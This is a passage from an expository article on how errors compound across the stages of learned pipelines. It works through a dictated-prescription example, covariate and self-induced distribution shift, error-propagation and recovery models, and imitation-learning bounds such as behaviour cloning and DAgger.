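# Out-of-distribution failure in multi-stage learned systems, and unsupervised components as a remedy

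## What is a multi-stage learned system, and when is it outside its training distribution?

A multi-stage learned system is an AI system that reaches its answer through several steps learned from data. A voice assistant turns sound into text and then text into a command. A program that answers questions about a long novel may first summarise the chapters and then work from the summaries. In both cases, an early mistake becomes part of the input to later steps, which may never have learned to handle it.

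A *stage* is one learned step that takes an input and passes its output to another step. A *pipeline* is a system whose stages run in sequence, each working from the output of earlier ones. *Upstream* means earlier in the pipeline, and *downstream* means later. Neighbouring fields use some of these words differently. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "stage" to mean a phase of a model's training. *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* (Sambasivan, 2021) uses "data cascades" to mean problems that begin during data collection and surface much later in the project. Neither usage concerns errors that pass between the steps of a running system.

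Some pipelines chain separate models. *Revisiting the Boundary between ASR and NLU* (2021) describes the traditional design for understanding speech, in which a speech recogniser writes a transcript and a second model works out what the text means. This modular design lets engineers build or replace either model separately, but the second model receives only the recogniser's best guess, without any measure of its uncertainty. Engineers can reduce this loss of information by passing on several candidate transcripts, or remove the boundary by training one network to go from sound to meaning.

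Other systems use one model repeatedly on its own output. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole novels this way in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). A fixed procedure cut the book into chunks, and the model summarised each one. The model then summarised the joined summaries, and this was repeated until a single summary remained. A language-model agent that acts, records what happened and reads its record before acting again has much the same structure. A reused model can repeat the same weakness at every pass, whereas the stages in a chain of separate models each have their own training data and weaknesses. The *horizon* is either the number of steps such a system must take or the number it can take before its success rate falls below a stated level.

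### A prescription read aloud

Suppose a doctor dictates a prescription to a three-stage pipeline. A speech recogniser transcribes the recording. An extractor copies the drug and dose from the transcript into two fields. A checker compares the dose with what is usual for that drug and either approves it or raises an alarm. The doctor says "fifteen milligrams" in an accent that was rare in the recogniser's training recordings, and the recogniser writes "fifty milligrams". The extractor puts 50 in the dose field, which is correct for the sentence it received. Doctors prescribe this drug at both doses, so the checker approves it.

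The case is invented, but it closely resembles a real system. *A Spoken Drug Prescription Dataset in French for Spoken Language Understanding* (Kocabiyikoglu, Portet and colleagues, 2022) describes a smartphone prototype in which Google's speech recogniser transcribed the prescriber's words and a dialogue system extracted the details and matched them to a drug database. In the full design, hospital software would then check the prescription against the patient's file, but the researchers left this step out of their data collection. The prototype also displayed the finished prescription for the prescriber to approve, while the invented pipeline has no such human check.

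People make the same mistake. *Communication of medication orders by telephone* (Koczmara, Jelincic and Perri, 2006) recounts a case in which a physician telephoned an order for 15 mg of hydralazine, a drug that lowers blood pressure. The nurse understood 50 mg and gave that dose, and the patient's blood pressure dropped sharply before fluids restored it. Both this paper and the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Improving the Safety of Telephone or Verbal Orders* (2006) list accent among the reasons listeners misinterpret orders. The standard precaution is to say the number twice, as "fifty milligrams" and then "five zero milligrams", as described in NCC MERP's *Recommendations to Reduce Medication Errors Associated with Verbal Medication Orders and Prescriptions*.

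Speech recognisers garble numbers too. *MultiMed* (2024) gives the example of "4 to 5" becoming "45", and ECRI's *Can We Ensure Medication Safety with the Use of Speech Recognition Software?* describes a patient who died after being transferred between facilities with a note that listed 80 units of insulin instead of 8. *The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (2025) found that medical speech recognition performed worse for speakers without a US accent, and gives the make-up of the training data as the likely reason.

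"Fifty" is dangerous more because it is plausible than because it is large. Koczmara and colleagues also describe a telephone order for 0.125 mg of digoxin, a heart drug, that someone wrote down as a range of ".1 - 5 mg". Staff caught the error because five milligrams is far too much digoxin. A dose-range check would also catch it, but would pass the fifty. Language models that write up medical conversations make errors harder to notice, because their output is tidy even when the transcript is wrong. *Beyond WER* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient who can climb "3 or 4 flights of stairs" before feeling breathless. Background noise caused this to be recorded as "three or four steps", which reads just as naturally.

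### Training distributions and inputs outside them

A learned model gets its behaviour from examples. Its *training distribution* is the population those examples came from, including which inputs occur, how often, and which answers go with them. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, write it as a joint probability $P_{train}(X, Y)$ over inputs $X$ and correct answers $Y$. Data the model receives after training are in-distribution if their distribution $P_{test}(X, Y)$ equals $P_{train}(X, Y)$, and out-of-distribution otherwise.

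The distinction matters because of how developers measure accuracy. Nobody can compute a model's true expected error, since nobody knows the true distribution. Developers instead take $n$ examples with known answers and average the error over them:

$$R_{emp}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer to input $x_i$, $y_i$ is the correct answer, and $L$ is the penalty for the difference. With enough fresh examples, this average comes close to the expected error on the population they were drawn from, but it may be far from the expected error on any other population. An *out-of-distribution input* to a stage is one so unlike the stage's training inputs that the stage's test accuracy is no longer evidence that its output is right. The output may still be right. The recogniser in the clinic, for example, might transcribe most sentences in the new accent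 correctly, but we can't infer this from its accuracy on the old test.

Tamang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of distribution shift. In a *covariate shift*, the inputs change, so $P(X)$ differs, but the rule that links input to answer, $P(Y|X)$, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The unfamiliar accent is broadly of this kind, since the sounds are new but the correct transcript is still what the doctor said. In a *semantic shift*, the rule changes, so the same input calls for a different answer.

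This applies to whole distributions, but a clinic handles one recording at a time. Wang and colleagues call a single input out-of-distribution when it is unlikely under the training distribution, for instance when its probability falls below a chosen threshold. They add that a large modern model has several training distributions, one for each phase of training. A coding request in an odd format may resemble plenty of text from the first, general phase but nothing from the later phase that taught the model to follow instructions. Developers often disclose little of this data, so an outsider may be unable to tell whether a given input resembles the training data.

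### Shift from the world and shift from the system itself

An *external shift* is a change in the data that enters the system from the world, such as doctors with a new accent. A *self-induced shift* is a change in a later step's inputs caused by the system's own earlier outputs, and it can occur without any change in the world.

Let $x$ be a recording, $t$ its correct transcript and $f_1$ the recogniser. Suppose the developers trained the extractor on $t$, using transcripts that people had typed and corrected. In use, the extractor receives $f_1(x)$ instead. If the recogniser leaves out punctuation or misspells rare drug names, the distribution of $f_1(x)$ differs from that of $t$. The extractor is then outside its training distribution even though the distribution of $x$ has not changed. This can happen with a recording made in a quiet room by a speaker with a familiar accent.

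Wu and colleagues encountered this problem when they reused one model at several stages to summarise novels. They trained each new version of the summariser on summaries written by a different, usually earlier, version, so the new version's own summaries lay outside its training distribution. They called the effect auto-induced distributional shift, a term from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), which uses it more broadly. For example, a system that recommends content can change what its users like, or drive some of them away, and so alter the data it receives next. In a pipeline, a model's outputs can change its later inputs without people being involved.

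The prescription example contains both shifts. The accent is an external shift for the recogniser, and the recogniser's error then alters what the extractor receives. The extractor's training data surely held many sentences like "fifty milligrams", but in training "fifty" meant fifty, and in this clinic it sometimes means fifteen. If $Y$ is the dose the doctor intended, $P(Y|X)$ has changed while $P(X)$ has hardly moved. An alarm that reacts only to odd-looking transcripts would therefore miss the error.

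The extractor also cannot work out the true dose from the text, because the recogniser has turned two different recordings into the same word. Zhan, Yu and Jia (2026) make this point about scientific data in *AI for Science Should Treat Measurement-to-Dataset Pipelines as Inference Components*. Many processing steps map distinct physical states to the same record, and a model that learns only from the record cannot recover the difference. One way to address the problem is *re-grounding*, which gives a later stage the original input as well as the previous stage's output. In the clinic, the checker would receive the recording as well as the extracted dose. Without some such correction, the mistake passes to later stages. It becomes a *compounding error* if earlier mistakes cause or enlarge later ones, so that the total error grows with the number of steps.

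### Oracle tests and cascaded tests

An *oracle test* gives a stage correct upstream input, while a *cascaded test* gives it the upstream stage's actual output. For the extractor, an oracle test would use transcripts that a person had checked, and a cascaded test would use the recogniser's transcripts of the same recordings. Both tests would score the extractor's output against the drug and dose that the doctor intended.

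*PCFBench* (Chen, Shu and Ren, 2026) builds the two tests into a benchmark for designing photonic crystal fibres, which are optical fibres that guide light using a fine internal pattern of holes or rods. Its pipeline has four stages, each run by a model that handles both images and text. The stages identify the fibre from a picture, estimate its optical properties, diagnose why it loses light and propose a change to the design. In oracle mode, each stage receives the correct answers from earlier stages, and in cascaded mode it receives the answers those stages actually gave. The difference between the two scores shows how much upstream errors lower performance. Every stage also receives image evidence directly, so the pipeline re-grounds, and a later stage can in principle correct an earlier mistake. By contrast, the three-step classifier in *Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical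 Offensive Language Detection* (2026) begins with a filter, and improving the other two steps cannot correct the filter's mistakes.

Chen and colleagues also compute a cascade rate, the share of cases with a wrong first stage in which the final design also fails. A weak design stage would fail on many of these fibres whatever input it received, so the rate should be read alongside how often the design is right when the first stage is right. For a similar reason, *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for long data-analysis tasks, assesses errors case by case. It counts an error as inherited only if the step was reasonable given its input, used the faulty result, and would probably have been right with a correct one. The extractor's 50 meets all three conditions.

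The gap between an oracle score and a cascaded score combines two problems that need different remedies. Sometimes the upstream stage has destroyed information. In *VākQA* (2026), a benchmark of spoken questions in Telugu, a recogniser replaced the word for ringworm with an unrelated word that sounds like it, so the model that answered the question received no mention of ringworm. At other times the information is intact but in an unfamiliar form, as with the missing punctuation, and a better-trained downstream stage could use it. An oracle test reveals neither problem, because it removes the faulty input before the stage receives it.

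### Learning with and without labels

A *label* is the correct answer for an input, usually supplied by a person. In *supervised learning*, a model trains on inputs and their labels. A speech recogniser, for example, might train on recordings that people have transcribed. In *unsupervised learning*, the model trains on inputs alone. It might group recordings by how they sound, and some groups might match accents that nobody had named. *Self-supervised learning* is unsupervised learning in which the target comes from the data. For example, developers might hide a short stretch of each recording and train the model to predict it from the rest.

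An *unsupervised component* is a part of a system that developers train or adjust without human labels or known correct answers. Other stages in the same system may learn from labels. An unsupervised component can still train on *pseudo-labels*, which are the system's own answers treated as correct. If the recogniser's mistaken "fifty" becomes a pseudo-label, further training will reinforce the error.

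Unlabelled data is attractive mostly because it is available sooner than labelled data. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) observe in *Explanation Shift* that new inputs tend to arrive without labels. On the first morning with a new group of doctors, the clinic already has recordings in the new accent, but it has no transcripts until somebody types them. Tamang and colleagues sort the remedies for covariate shift by the data they require from the new conditions. Transfer learning, which retrains an existing model for a related task, needs labelled examples. Domain adaptation needs only unlabelled examples, and domain generalisation needs no examples from the new conditions.

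Wang and colleagues argue that an update to a model can encode only information that was present in the data behind it. A thousand unlabelled recordings may well show that the vowels are different here, but it is much less clear whether they also show that this doctor meant fifteen. That may depend on where in the pipeline the data are used. Researchers have tried unlabelled data in four roles: pretraining each stage, correcting the intermediate results that stages pass to one another, adapting the system during use, and finding the steps that went wrong.

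## How fast can errors grow from stage to stage?

Suppose that each of the three stages in the prescription pipeline handles 95% of its inputs correctly. Suppose too that a mistake at one stage makes mistakes elsewhere neither more nor less likely, and that no later stage repairs it. The right dose then comes out with probability 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. At 85% per stage, the figure is 61%. For $n$ stages with accuracy $p$, the product rule gives

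$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

The same rule gives a horizon. To find how many steps a system can take before its success rate falls to a level $s$, set $p^n = s$ and take logarithms:

$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

With $s = 0.5$, the horizon is 69 steps for $p = 0.99$ and 693 steps for $p = 0.999$. When errors are rare, $-\ln p$ is almost equal to the error rate, so this horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, and a tenfold cut in errors makes it about ten times longer. A 100-question test of single steps can easily miss this gain, because the two systems would differ by about one mistake. If the system with $p = 0.99$ must succeed nine times in ten instead of half the time, its horizon falls from 69 steps to ten.

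### LeCun's argument against autoregressive models

An autoregressive language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the text so far. If every token counts as a step, a single page takes hundreds. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used the product rule to argue that such models are bound to fail on long outputs. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the argument with a 1% error rate per token, at which a 100-token answer is entirely right only 37% of the time.

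LeCun repeated the claim in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun said language models "are doomed" for this reason, but granted that independent errors were a strong assumption. Fridman asked whether training might instead make the process correct itself. LeCun objected to the way these models generate text, but according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he credited their success to self-supervised learning, which he had long championed.

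Independence matters less to the argument than this exchange suggests. By the chain rule of probability,

$$P(\text{all right}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(\text{step } t \text{ right} \mid \text{all earlier steps right})$$

and this holds however the errors are related. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, use it to prove a guarantee in product form without assuming independence. If a step that starts from correct work succeeds with probability $p$, then $p^n$ is the chance of a flawless run. Accuracy may collapse after the first mistake, but by then the run is already flawed.

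Independence matters if $p$ is an average over all runs, including those that have already gone wrong. If three stages are each right 95% of the time and all fail on the same recordings, the pipeline succeeds 95% of the time. If they always fail on different recordings, it succeeds 85% of the time. A pipeline with 69 steps, each right 99% of the time, could succeed anywhere from 31% to 99% of the time.

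There is evidence that language models' errors depend on one another. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) reports that two models predicted the last digit of an answer more accurately, and with more confidence, when the digits before it were right, even though the last digit in these problems could be worked out without them.

LeCun's conclusion depends more on the assumption that one wrong token ruins the answer. Most questions have many acceptable answers, so *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) counts an output as a success if it lies within a chosen distance of a reference answer. For a computer program, the distance might be the number of failed tests, so an odd variable name would not increase it. A model can also correct a wrong intermediate result a few lines later.

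Arbuzov and colleagues add that some tokens matter far more than others. They separate $k$ key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, from the rest, and give each group its own error rate:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{key})^k (1-e_{non})^{n-k}$$

In one measurement, about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended on distant context. If a 1,000-token answer has 90 such tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, and no errors elsewhere, it is right 40% of the time. If every token had a 1% chance of error, the answer would be right 0.004% of the time.

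If key tokens stayed at 9% of the text, their number $k$ would grow in proportion to the text's length $n$, and success would still decay exponentially. If $k$ grows only as the logarithm of $n$, success falls much more slowly, as a power of $n$. For success to level off, $k$ has to stop growing, and errors on the other tokens have to become rare fast enough that their total stays bounded. Arbuzov and colleagues offer the slower growth of $k$ as a hypothesis. They call their model a synthesis and say that nobody has yet measured $k$ and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

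LeCun has more recently put his case in other terms. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he names three limits of language models: exact prediction fails on noisy data from the physical world, a pure language model has no model of the world to plan with, and supervised training cannot cover the endless variety of questions people ask. The third concerns out-of-distribution inputs. He does not list compounding error, though he does not retract his earlier argument either.

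### Errors in numerical outputs

A drug name is either right or wrong, but a stage that outputs a number can be slightly off, and later stages can enlarge or shrink the discrepancy. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, derive a bound for this case. Let $g_k$ be the function that stage $k$ should compute and $\hat g_k$ the function it learned. The stage should receive $x_{k-1}$ but actually receives $\hat x_{k-1}$. Write $e_k = |\hat x_k - x_k|$ for the error after stage $k$. Adding and subtracting $g_k(\hat x_{k-1})$ splits this error into two parts:

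$$e_k \le |\hat g_k(\hat x_{k-1}) - g_k(\hat x_{k-1})| + |g_k(\hat x_{k-1}) - g_k(x_{k-1})|$$

The first part is the stage's own error on the input it received. Let $\varepsilon_k$ be an upper limit on it. The second part is the damage that the faulty input would do even to a perfect stage. If a perfect stage magnifies differences between inputs by a factor of at most $L_k$, then

$$e_k \le \varepsilon_k + L_k e_{k-1}$$

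For example, a program that multiplies a patient's weight by 2 mg per kilogram has $\varepsilon = 0$ and $L = 2$. It makes no error of its own, but turns a 3 kg error in the weight into a 6 mg error in the dose.

The first stage starts from a correct input, so $e_0 = 0$. Applying the inequality three times gives

$$e_3 \le \varepsilon_3 + L_3\varepsilon_2 + L_3L_2\varepsilon_1$$

and for $n$ stages

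$$e_n \le \sum_{k=1}^{n} \varepsilon_k \prod_{j=k+1}^{n} L_j$$

Each stage's own error is multiplied by the magnification factors of all later stages. The table shows the bound for three stages with the same $L$. Each stage's own error is 0.01, except where the table gives 0.05 for the first stage.

| Case | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L = 2$ | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
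| $L = 0.5$ | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.0175 |
| $L = 2$, first stage's error 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| $L = 0.5$, first stage's error 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.0275 |

With $L = 2$, the bound roughly doubles at every stage and passes 10 at the tenth. With $L = 1$, it grows by 0.01 per stage. With $L = 0.5$, it never exceeds 0.02, however long the pipeline is. An extra 0.04 of error in the first stage adds 0.16 to the final bound when $L = 2$, but only 0.01 when $L = 0.5$. The same extra error in the last stage adds 0.04 in both cases, so when later stages magnify errors, improving the early stages reduces the bound most.

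The idea extends to stages that output text. In *What Can a Leaderboard Certify?*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define $L$ as a limit on how far apart a stage's output distributions can be, given how far apart its input distributions are. They imagine two modules that write literature reviews. The first scores 0.8 times the share of the required papers it receives, and the second scores 0.5 times that share. The first module's search stage finds 20% of the papers and the second's finds 40%, so they score 0.16 and 0.20, and the second appears to be better. If both received half the papers, the first would score 0.40 and the second 0.25. The first module also has the larger $L$, so its score falls more when its search stage deteriorates.

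### Why a test score cannot supply ε

The first part of the error depends on $\hat x_{k-1}$, the input the stage actually receives, which is usually wrong if an earlier stage has erred, so Rocha and colleagues require their condition to hold for all inputs. A test score is much weaker evidence because it averages over familiar inputs. A stage that is exact on 99 inputs and off by 1 on the hundredth has an average error of 0.01. Han and colleagues limit their bounds to the tasks and states that an evaluation reaches.

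Rocha and colleagues trained a small network to compute $x^2$ for inputs between −1 and 4, and its largest error in that range was 0.27. Networks of this type approximate a curve with straight segments and extend the last segment indefinitely beyond the training data. The tangent to the curve at $x = 4$ reaches 64 at $x = 10$, where the correct answer is 100. No value of $\varepsilon$ estimated inside the training range would cover that error of 36.

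Splitting the error differently only moves the difficulty to $L_k$. If we add and subtract $\hat g_k(x_{k-1})$ instead, the first part concerns correct inputs, which an oracle test examines. But $L_k$ then describes the learned stage rather than the perfect one, so developers would need to know how strongly the learned stage reacts to inputs it never saw in training.

This can turn a stage that appears to dampen errors into one that enlarges them. Suppose that $L = 0.5$ and that the stage's own error is 0.01 plus 0.6 times the error in its input, because worse inputs are less familiar. The recursion becomes

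$$e_k \le 0.01 + 1.1\,e_{k-1}$$

and the bound reaches 0.57 by the twentieth stage instead of staying below 0.02. Oracle tests would have given no warning, since the additional error is zero when the input is correct. Similar feedback in sequential decisions can make total error grow quadratically or even exponentially with the number of steps.

### Repair

A system can repair a mistake by catching it before the next stage receives it. Suppose a task takes 300 steps, and each step succeeds with probability $p = 0.99$. If the system restarts from the beginning until an entire run is flawless, it needs about 20 runs on average, or about 6,100 steps. If a perfect checker lets it retry only the failed step, it needs about 303 steps on average.

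Real checkers make mistakes. Liu and colleagues analyse a procedure that allows up to $R$ attempts at each step and keeps the first result to pass the check. Let $\rho$ be the largest chance that the checker rejects an attempt, and $\alpha$ the largest chance that an accepted result is wrong, in both cases when earlier work is correct. The probability that all $n$ steps are right is then at least

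$$[(1-\rho^R)(1-\alpha)]^n$$

Extra attempts shrink $\rho^R$, the chance of running out of attempts, but leave $\alpha$ unchanged. For this formula to guarantee 95% success over 100 steps, fewer than about 0.05% of accepted results can be wrong. The product rule therefore still applies, but to the errors the checker misses instead of the errors the stage makes. The guarantee holds even in the worst case, where no later step can undo an accepted mistake.

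Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, model what happens when later repair is possible. At each step a run is sound, contaminated or failed. A sound run becomes contaminated with probability $q$. A contaminated run recovers with probability $r$, fails permanently with probability $b$, and otherwise stays contaminated. If $S_t$, $C_t$ and $F_t$ are the shares of runs in these three states after $t$ steps, the shares one step later are

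$$S_{t+1} = (1-q)\,S_t + r\,C_t$$

$$C_{t+1} = q\,S_t + (1-r-b)\,C_t$$

$$F_{t+1} = F_t + b\,C_t$$

With illustrative values of $q = 0.03$ and $b = 0.05$ and no recovery, about 10% of runs avoid permanent failure for 100 steps, and about 5% are sound at the end. Raising the recovery probability $r$ to 0.25 lifts both figures to about 60%, and the number of steps before half the runs have failed rises from about 44 to about 150. This happens because every contaminated run eventually either recovers or fails, and the share that fails, $b/(r+b)$, drops from 100% when $r = 0$ to one in six when $r = 0.25$.

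Preventing mistakes also helps, since halving $q$ without any recovery would raise survival at 100 steps to about 31%. Recovery helps more here, partly because permanent failure is slow to follow contamination, which leaves time for a repair. With $r = 0.25$, survival still declines exponentially in the long run, but more slowly. If $b = 0$, no run ever fails permanently, and the share of sound runs settles at $r/(q+r)$, or 89%, however long the task. Whether $b = 0$ is realistic depends on whether mistakes can be undone, which is possible for a badly written paragraph but not for an injected dose.

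These probabilities are hard to estimate from real runs because contamination is often invisible. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) builds a related model from labels on an agent's recorded behaviour, in which a run can end in either success or failure. It warns that the fitted states do not capture everything hidden in the agent or its environment. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) divides contamination by origin and gives each kind its own recovery rate. A badly formed command fails visibly when the software rejects it, while a well-formed but mistaken command runs without raising an error.

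That model also has a severity parameter, the fraction of accuracy that a contaminated run loses. The overall loss of accuracy is the severity multiplied by the share of contaminated runs. A 10% loss could therefore mean that 20% of runs lose 50% of their accuracy, or that 50% of runs lose 20%. The researchers check whether their estimates of severity and recovery are correlated, since a strong correlation would suggest that the data cannot separate the two.

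### What data would refute each model

| Model | Main assumption | Data that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Product rule | Every step that starts from correct work is equally accurate, and any mistake ruins the result | Runs that succeed despite a mistake, or accuracy from correct work that changes along the run |
| Two-rate model | Key tokens grow more slowly than the text, and errors on other tokens become rarer | Key tokens that remain a constant share of ever longer texts |
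| Error-propagation bound | $\varepsilon_k$ and $L_k$ hold for every input the stage may receive | A single case in which the error exceeds the bound |
| Three-state model | The chance of recovery is the same for every contaminated run | Recovery that becomes less likely with time, or depends on the kind of mistake |

The shape of a success curve is weak evidence by itself. Under the product rule, the logarithm of the success rate falls in a straight line as steps are added. Under the three-state model, it also approaches a straight line. With the illustrative numbers above and $r = 0.25$, the slope of that line corresponds to a failure rate of about 0.5% per step, although new mistakes occur in 3% of sound steps.

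A curved line can also be misleading. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks have $p = 0.999$ and the other half $p = 0.95$, and that every task obeys the product rule exactly. After 69 steps, 48% of all runs are flawless. Squaring that predicts 23% after 138 steps, but the true figure is 44%, because nearly all the runs still flawless at 69 steps are on the easy tasks. An analyst who pooled the results could mistake the higher figure for recovery. Wang and colleagues raise the reverse problem, that a drop in accuracy after an error may partly reflect a hard task, since errors do not occur at random.

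Repeated runs of the same task remove much of this confusion. Experimenters can do better by inserting a mistake at a known step and comparing the run with an untouched one, because they then know when the contamination began and can count the steps before the system repairs it or fails.

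## Why do a model's own mistakes lead it into unfamiliar situations?

Suppose engineers train a model to steer a car by copying a good human driver. Ten times a second, they record the camera's view and which of a few steering positions the driver chose, and the model learns to predict the position from the picture. On new recordings of the same driver, it chooses correctly 99.9% of the time. But when the model steers the car itself, it turns slightly too little on one bend, and the car drifts towards the verge. The driver never let that happen, so the recordings contain no pictures taken from the verge and no examples of steering back. The model's next choice is therefore close to arbitrary, and a bad one takes the car further off course.

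*Imitation learning* is learning from demonstrations. In its simplest form, *behaviour cloning*, a model is trained by supervised learning, with the situations the expert encounters, or *states*, as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. The result is a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each state. The road stays the same, but the policy's actions determine which states come next, so the policy itself causes the shift.

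### From one slip to a quadratic bound

Let $\varepsilon$ be the policy's error rate on the expert's states, averaged over a run of $H$ steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Assume that the expert always acts the same way in the same state. Until the policy first disagrees with the expert, it passes through the same states as the expert would, so the measured error rate still applies. If $\varepsilon_s$ is the error rate at step $s$, the chance of a disagreement by step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_t$, which is at most $\varepsilon H$. After a disagreement the policy can lose at most 1 per step. If $J$ is the expected total cost, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi^*$ the expert, then

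$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le \sum_{t=1}^{H} P(\text{disagreement by step } t) \le H \cdot \varepsilon H = \varepsilon H^2$$

Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved this bound in 2010. It limits the loss from runs that contain mistakes, while the product rule gives the probability of a run without any.

In the worst case, a model that makes one mistake fails at every later step. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) calculate the expected loss for this case in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, and the model then fails at all $H-t+1$ steps from $t$ to $H$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the expected losses are as follows.

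| Horizon | Steps lost if each mistake costs one step | Steps lost if the first mistake is final | Bound $\varepsilon H^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Increasing the driving time from one second to ten multiplies the loss by about 90. After that, the loss grows more slowly only because it can't exceed the number of steps in the run.

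The loss can grow this way even when mistakes can be reversed. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites an example from sequence prediction. Its formula fits a string of yes-or-no outputs in which one mistake inverts every later output until a second mistake inverts them back. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the formula gives about 284 wrong outputs over 1,000 steps.

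### DAgger

Ross and his co-authors proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. In the driving example it works like this:

1. Record the expert and train a first policy by behaviour cloning.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the states it reaches, including the verge.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of those states.
4. Add the new examples to all the earlier ones and retrain on the whole set.
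5. Repeat from step 2, and finally keep the policy that does best in validation.

The expert can also take some actions during the early rounds, because a poor first policy may reach states that later policies never will. Ross and colleagues found that the simpler version, in which the expert acts only in the first round, often worked best.

Their guarantee comes from imagining runs in which the policy acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert finishes. Moving the handover one step later changes the expected cost only if policy and expert disagree at that step. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Moving the handover from the start of the run to the end then gives

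$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,\varepsilon H$$

For DAgger itself, the theorem adds a constant and requires roughly $uH$ rounds of training. If the expert needs at most five steps to return the car to its lane after a steering mistake, the formula limits the loss over 1,000 steps to 5, compared with 368 if the car never recovers from its first mistake.

The bound stays linear only if the task has *recoverability*, meaning that $u$ stays small as the horizon grows. An expert driver can recover after drifting onto the verge, but not after driving into a ravine. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, $u$ is as large as $H$ and the bound is quadratic again. Also, $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate on states the policy itself reaches, which are more varied than the expert's. If no policy the learner can represent does well on both road and verge, $\varepsilon$ stays high however many rounds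 the engineers run.

DAgger outperformed the earlier methods Ross and colleagues compared it with in a racing game and in *Super Mario Bros.* However, it needs an expert on call and a safe place to make mistakes, and many applications have neither.

### Is the quadratic growth inevitable?

Rajaraman and colleagues asked how well any algorithm can do with $N$ demonstrations in a world with $S$ states, rather than taking the error rate as given. Behaviour cloning of a deterministic expert achieves an error rate of order $S/N$ and so a loss of at most order $SH^2/N$. They proved that no algorithm does better on every problem, even one that can run $N$ episodes and query the expert throughout. Some states never come up in training, so the learner has no information about what the expert would do there or where each action leads. A problem can be designed so that reaching these states causes a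 large loss.

DAgger therefore can't beat behaviour cloning in the worst case. This does not contradict DAgger's linear bound, which guarantees an improvement only if mistakes are recoverable. Rajaraman and colleagues also show that a learner can reduce the loss to order $SH^{3/2}/N$ if it already knows how every action changes the state, as it might from an accurate simulator. They point out a gap in Ross and Bagnell's original argument, which showed that a policy with error rate $\varepsilon$ can lose $\varepsilon H^2$. On the problem used in that argument, behaviour cloning makes no errors after a single demonstration.

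Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, took up the gap between what an error rate permits and what training actually produces. Their analysis relies on the logarithmic loss, which charges a policy $-\log p$ when it gave probability $p$ to the expert's action. The probabilities along a run multiply, so these charges add up to minus the logarithm of the probability of the expert's whole sequence of choices. Minimising them fits the distribution of complete runs, where counting wrong actions treats each step separately. If $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from, $n$ the number of demonstrations and $R$ the most reward a run can earn, the loss relative to a deterministic expert is of order

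$$\frac{R \log|\Pi|}{n}$$

The horizon $H$ does not appear explicitly in the bound, but the loss can still depend on it. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then $R = H$ and the loss grows linearly with $H$. If the learner also has a separate policy for each step, with no shared parameters, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $H$ too and the loss grows quadratically, which is consistent with the 2020 result. The loss can also depend on $H$ if the expert acts partly at random. The bound also requires one of the available policies to match the expert exactly.

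Foster and colleagues trained policies for a simulated walking robot and an Atari game at several horizons. As the horizon grew, the loss, scaled so that longer runs could not earn more reward, stayed flat for the robot and fell slightly for the game. In their view, querying the expert, as DAgger does, often helps in practice, but the assumptions of current theory are too coarse to explain why.

### Actions on a continuous scale

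A steering wheel can stop at any angle, and no learner reproduces a real number exactly. If only exact matches count as correct, the error rate is 100% from the first step, and the earlier guarantees are uninformative. The important questions are how far off each action is and whether the discrepancy grows.

The errors of a model trained to imitate an expert can grow exponentially, even in systems that look harmless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves this for systems where the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially fast, with or without the expert in control, and the expert's actions vary smoothly with the state. For any method that learns only from demonstrations and returns a smooth, deterministic policy, there are problems of this kind on which the policy's error in use is exponentially larger than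 its error on the expert's states.

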